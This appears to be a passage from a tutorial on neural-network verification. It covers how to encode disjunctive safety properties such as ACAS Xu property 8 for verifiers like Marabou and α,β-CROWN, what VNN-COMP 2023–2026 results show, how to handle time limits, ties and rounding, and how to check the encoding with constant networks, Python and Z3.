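Bound propagation can handle networks the size of VGGNet-16, which classifies photographs from 150,528 input values and has 138 million parameters. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the benchmark's robustness properties for this network, though these properties concern only the top label.

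If a controller has 200 rules, each with its own input box and three disjuncts, there are 600 queries on 200 boxes, and step 2 applies again. All the queries belong in one file, because starting α,β-CROWN 600 times would take 56 minutes.

A native disjunction suits this property poorly because the input ranges are inside the "or". Until Marabou picks a rule, it can only compute bounds over the box that encloses all 200 regions, and those bounds are loose. If the rules come as one nested formula with overlapping conditions, on-demand enumeration can sort them into regions first.

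### What the competition results can show

In the 2023 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 721 instances with a GPU, and Marabou solved 594 without one. Wu and colleagues report that Marabou came second overall and scored highest among the verifiers that used only CPUs. Brix and colleagues report that it came third in 2024, behind α,β-CROWN and PyRAT. PyRAT also ran without a GPU that year.

Marabou does not appear in the two newest VNN-COMP rankings. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks α,β-CROWN first in the main track with 2,575 instances solved, followed by NeuralSAT with 2,437 and PyRAT with 2,092. In the 2026 main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances, Vibecheck 3,108, PyRAT 2,679 and NeuralSAT 2,637.

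Both years used the same 186 ACAS Xu instances:

| Verifier | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 186 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 185 | 186 |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | 186 |
| CORA | 183 | 184 |
| NeuralSAT | 186 | 183 |
| nnenum | 186 | 183 |
| Bright | did not enter | 179 |
| ACT | did not enter | 178 |
| NNV | 110 | 177 |
| SobolBox | 161 | 157 |
| n2v | did not enter | 118 |
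| SuperSimple | did not enter | 92 |
| Agate | did not enter | 85 |

These totals say almost nothing about disjunctions. A verifier could score 180 on properties 1 to 4 alone, without handling a single "or".

Many other differences affect the totals. Teams choose their own hardware and settings, and a verifier scores no points on a benchmark it doesn't enter. In 2024 Marabou entered 11 of the 20 benchmarks, while α,β-CROWN entered all of them. Results can also change even when the method stays the same. NeuralSAT's result went from 186 to 183, although both reports list the same version of its code.

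The times for individual instances are slightly more informative. The instances appear to follow the order of the properties, so the last six should be properties 5 to 10. Only five of the 13 verifiers settled property 6, which has two input boxes and four disjuncts. PyRAT took 10.3 seconds on property 6 and 1.6 seconds on property 10, which has the same safe set but only one box. For nnenum, the times were 36.4 and 2.6 seconds. The extra box may explain only part of the gap, as with Reluplex's times for the same two properties.

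### An experiment that would isolate the encoding

A fair test would keep the solver, network, processor and total time limit the same and change only how the solver receives the "or". Marabou is the natural choice because it accepts every version:

- one query with a native disjunction of the simplified disjuncts,
- one query with the unsimplified clauses,
- one query per disjunct, each in a fresh run,
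- one query per disjunct in a single run that loads the network only once.

Comparing the last two versions would separate startup time from search time. The time limit should apply to the whole property, since a limit per query would give the split versions more time. Each version should run with several random seeds because Marabou's search is partly random. The results should list sat and unsat properties separately, because separate queries can stop early on a sat property if a satisfiable query happens to run first, but must all finish on an unsat one.

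Afzal and colleagues ran part of this experiment when they compared Marabou's direct encoding with extra layers, but they didn't test separate queries. The comparison with separate queries is also missing from the evaluations of Marabou 2.0 and Picid and from the 2025 and 2026 competition reports. The preference for splitting in step 2 is therefore based on the speed of bound-propagation verifiers in general.

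### Combining verdicts under a time limit

One genuine counterexample refutes the property, but proving it requires unsat from every query. If 599 of 600 queries return unsat and the last returns unknown, the property remains undecided. The 599 verdicts are still valid, so the user has to rerun only the last query.

Every query must finish, and the chance that they all do falls as the list gets longer. Suppose each query has a 95 percent chance of finishing within its limit, independently of the others. The chance that all 36 queries for "the correct label stays in the top 2 of 10" finish is then 0.95³⁶, or about 16 percent. If each query has a 99 percent chance, the figure is about 70 percent.

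A shared time limit makes this worse. If the 36 queries run in sequence and split the ACAS Xu limit of 116 seconds equally, each gets 116 / 36 ≈ 3.2 seconds. That is less than α,β-CROWN's startup time, so separate runs would end before any verification began. Within a single run, dividing the time equally still wastes some of it. Suppose 35 queries take half a second each and the last takes 60 seconds. Together they need 77.5 seconds, which is within the limit, but the last query times out if it gets only 3.2 seconds.

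A better approach is to give each query one second, then divide the remaining time among the unsettled ones. In this example, the first round takes 18.5 seconds and leaves 97.5 for the difficult query. A user with enough processors can instead start all 36 queries at once and give each the full 116 seconds. This is realistic for small networks, since the competition's machine without a graphics processor has 64 virtual processors.

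One sat verdict ends the whole task, so searching every disjunct for a counterexample before trying to prove any of them unsat can also save time.

### Translation errors and how they show

If a translation error makes the violation condition too wide, the verifier may return a false sat, which the user can catch by running the network on the counterexample and evaluating the original property. If the error makes the condition too narrow, the verifier may return a false unsat, which comes with no counterexample to check.

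If the user sends the verifier the property instead of its negation, the verifier searches for an input on which the network behaves correctly, and it usually finds one immediately. The typical sign of this mistake is a sat verdict with a "counterexample" that satisfies the property. An unsat verdict is more dangerous, because it means that every input violates the property but the user would read it as a proof that the property holds.

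If you omit the query for property 8's strong right disjunct, a network that wrongly advises strong right can pass. The verdicts on the other two disjuncts won't reveal the omission.

**Incompatible dialects of VNN-LIB.** Version 1.0 has incompatible variants. Version 2.0 addresses this by providing parsers for several programming languages, but support is still uneven. According to Ladner and colleagues, verifiers in 2026 fell back to version 1.0 when they encountered an unfamiliar construct. Agate's parser did not support strict inequalities. A parser may also accept a file and misread it, which is worse than a harmless error message.

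Disjunctive properties deserve their own tests, as ACT's results on ACAS Xu show. ACT gave three wrong answers, each time reporting sat for an unsat instance. If the instances follow the order of the properties, these errors were on properties 5, 9 and 10, whose violation conditions are all four-way "or"s. ACT gave no wrong answer on the 180 instances without an "or". Ladner and colleagues don't give a cause, but the pattern suggests a fault in how ACT handled the "or".

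Constant networks can reveal all three kinds of error. Such a network ignores its input and always returns the same scores, so the user knows the correct verdict in advance. For property 8, five are enough:

| Scores y₀ to y₄ | Lowest score | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 2, 2 | clear of conflict | unsat |
| 1, 0, 2, 2, 2 | weak left | unsat |
| 1, 1, 0, 2, 2 | weak right | sat |
| 1, 1, 2, 0, 2 | strong left | sat |
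| 1, 1, 2, 2, 0 | strong right | sat |

If the user sends the property instead of its negation, all five verdicts are wrong. A missing disjunct changes one of the last three. The tests run the actual file through the verifier, so they also cover the verifier's parser. The user should record the versions of both VNN-LIB and ONNX, the standard file format for networks, because a query's meaning depends on both. Roy and colleagues note that people sometimes omit the versions.

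### Ties and strict inequalities

Negating "≤" gives ">", but many verifiers accept only "≤" and "≥". The user then has two imperfect options.

The first option is to replace ">" with "≥", as in the Marabou code for property 8. An unsat result still proves the original property, but the counterexample from a sat result may be a tie that doesn't violate it. If the scores are ReLU outputs, ties can occur throughout a whole region of inputs, because every inactive ReLU outputs exactly 0.

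The other option is to require a small margin, for example y₀ − y₂ ≥ 0.000001 instead of y₀ > y₂. This excludes ties, but also real violations smaller than the margin.

DNNV uses the smallest margin that floating-point precision allows. It replaces "<" with "≤" and lowers the constant to the next representable number. For example, ACAS Xu property 1 is violated when y₀ > 1500, or equivalently −y₀ < −1500. Single-precision numbers near 1500 are about 0.00012 apart, so the atom becomes −y₀ ≤ −1500.00012. This misses a real-valued score such as 1500.00005, which a network running in single precision can't output. The omission does matter if the verifier's verdict is supposed to hold for exact arithmetic.

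It makes sense to try "≥" first. If the verdict is unsat, the user doesn't need to consider ties. If the only counterexamples are ties, the user has to find out what the deployed system does when two scores are equal, then either accept the counterexamples or repeat the query with a margin and state that margin in the result.

### Rounding errors

Computers round the result of nearly every operation, and different hardware may round differently. In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to one millionth.

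The tolerance raised the number of wrong results from 55 to 437 for SobolBox, which doesn't guarantee its unsat verdicts, and from 7 to 58 for the other verifiers combined. All the additional wrong results were unsat verdicts. A tolerance can change the correct answer, because an instance that is unsat as written may be sat once its constraints are slightly looser.

For 2026 the organisers separated exact counterexamples from near misses. In both cases, the input must satisfy the specification exactly. If the outputs, computed by a fixed reference program, also satisfy it exactly, the counterexample proves the instance sat. If the outputs miss by up to 0.0001, the verifier keeps its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another verifier's unsat verdict.

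Users can check their own counterexamples the same way, by running each one on the hardware that will run the network. For unsat verdicts, they can have the verifier prove the property with a margin larger than the expected rounding error. PyRAT can also account for rounding in its bounds when it runs on a CPU.

Even when the translation is correct, a fault in the verifier can produce a wrong answer. In 2024, the competition version of Marabou passed some image networks to Gurobi, which could report that no solution existed where counterexamples were expected. The α,β-CROWN team discovered the problem. When no certificate is available, the best substitute is a second verifier that works differently.

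### Two checks on the formula

The user can also check the rewriting without any network, because it concerns only the scores. One way is to evaluate the original formula and the DNF on many lists of scores and compare the results. For property 8, this takes a few lines of Python:

```
from itertools import product

def violation(y):       # neither safe advisory has the lowest score
    return min(y) not in (y[0], y[1])

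def dnf(y):             # some unsafe advisory beats both safe ones
    return any(y[k] < y[0] and y[k] < y[1] for k in (2, 3, 4))

for y in product(range(5), repeat=5):
    assert violation(y) == dnf(y), y
```

The loop tries all 5⁵ = 3,125 lists of five scores from 0 to 4. The formula only compares scores with each other, so its truth depends only on their order, including ties. Five values are enough to produce every such order, so for this formula the test amounts to a proof. Without the disjunct for strong right, 242 of the lists fail. With "≤" in place of "<", 925 fail, all of which contain ties. Random decimals would almost never produce a tie, so they would miss this second error.

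Formulas with constants or weighted sums have no such short list, and sampling can miss a disjunct that covers only a small region. An SMT solver can search all real numbers instead. The user asks it for scores on which the two formulas disagree, here with the solver Z3:

```
from z3 import Reals, And, Or, Not, Xor, Solver

y = Reals("y0 y1 y2 y3 y4")
safe = Or([And([y[a] <= y[b] for b in range(5)]) for a in (0, 1)])
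dnf = Or([And(y[k] < y[0], y[k] < y[1]) for k in (2, 3, 4)])

s = Solver()
s.add(Xor(Not(safe), dnf))
print(s.check())        # unsat: the formulas always agree
```

If the solver returns sat, it can also give the scores that cause the disagreement. The query has five variables and no neurons, so solving it takes far less work than verifying the network.

If "not safe and not dnf" is unsat, the DNF covers every violation, and the user can rely on the verifier's unsat verdicts. If "safe and dnf" is unsat, the DNF contains only violations, so a sat verdict can't be caused by an error in the rewriting. A user who deliberately replaced "<" with "≤" should expect the first check to pass and the second to fail on ties.

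Both checks should use the formula from the final VNN-LIB file, since a later step can still drop a line. If the property has several input regions, the comparison should also include the input variables and their ranges. Neither check can detect a mistake in the input units or the output order. To catch those, the user can run the network on a few inputs with known advisories.
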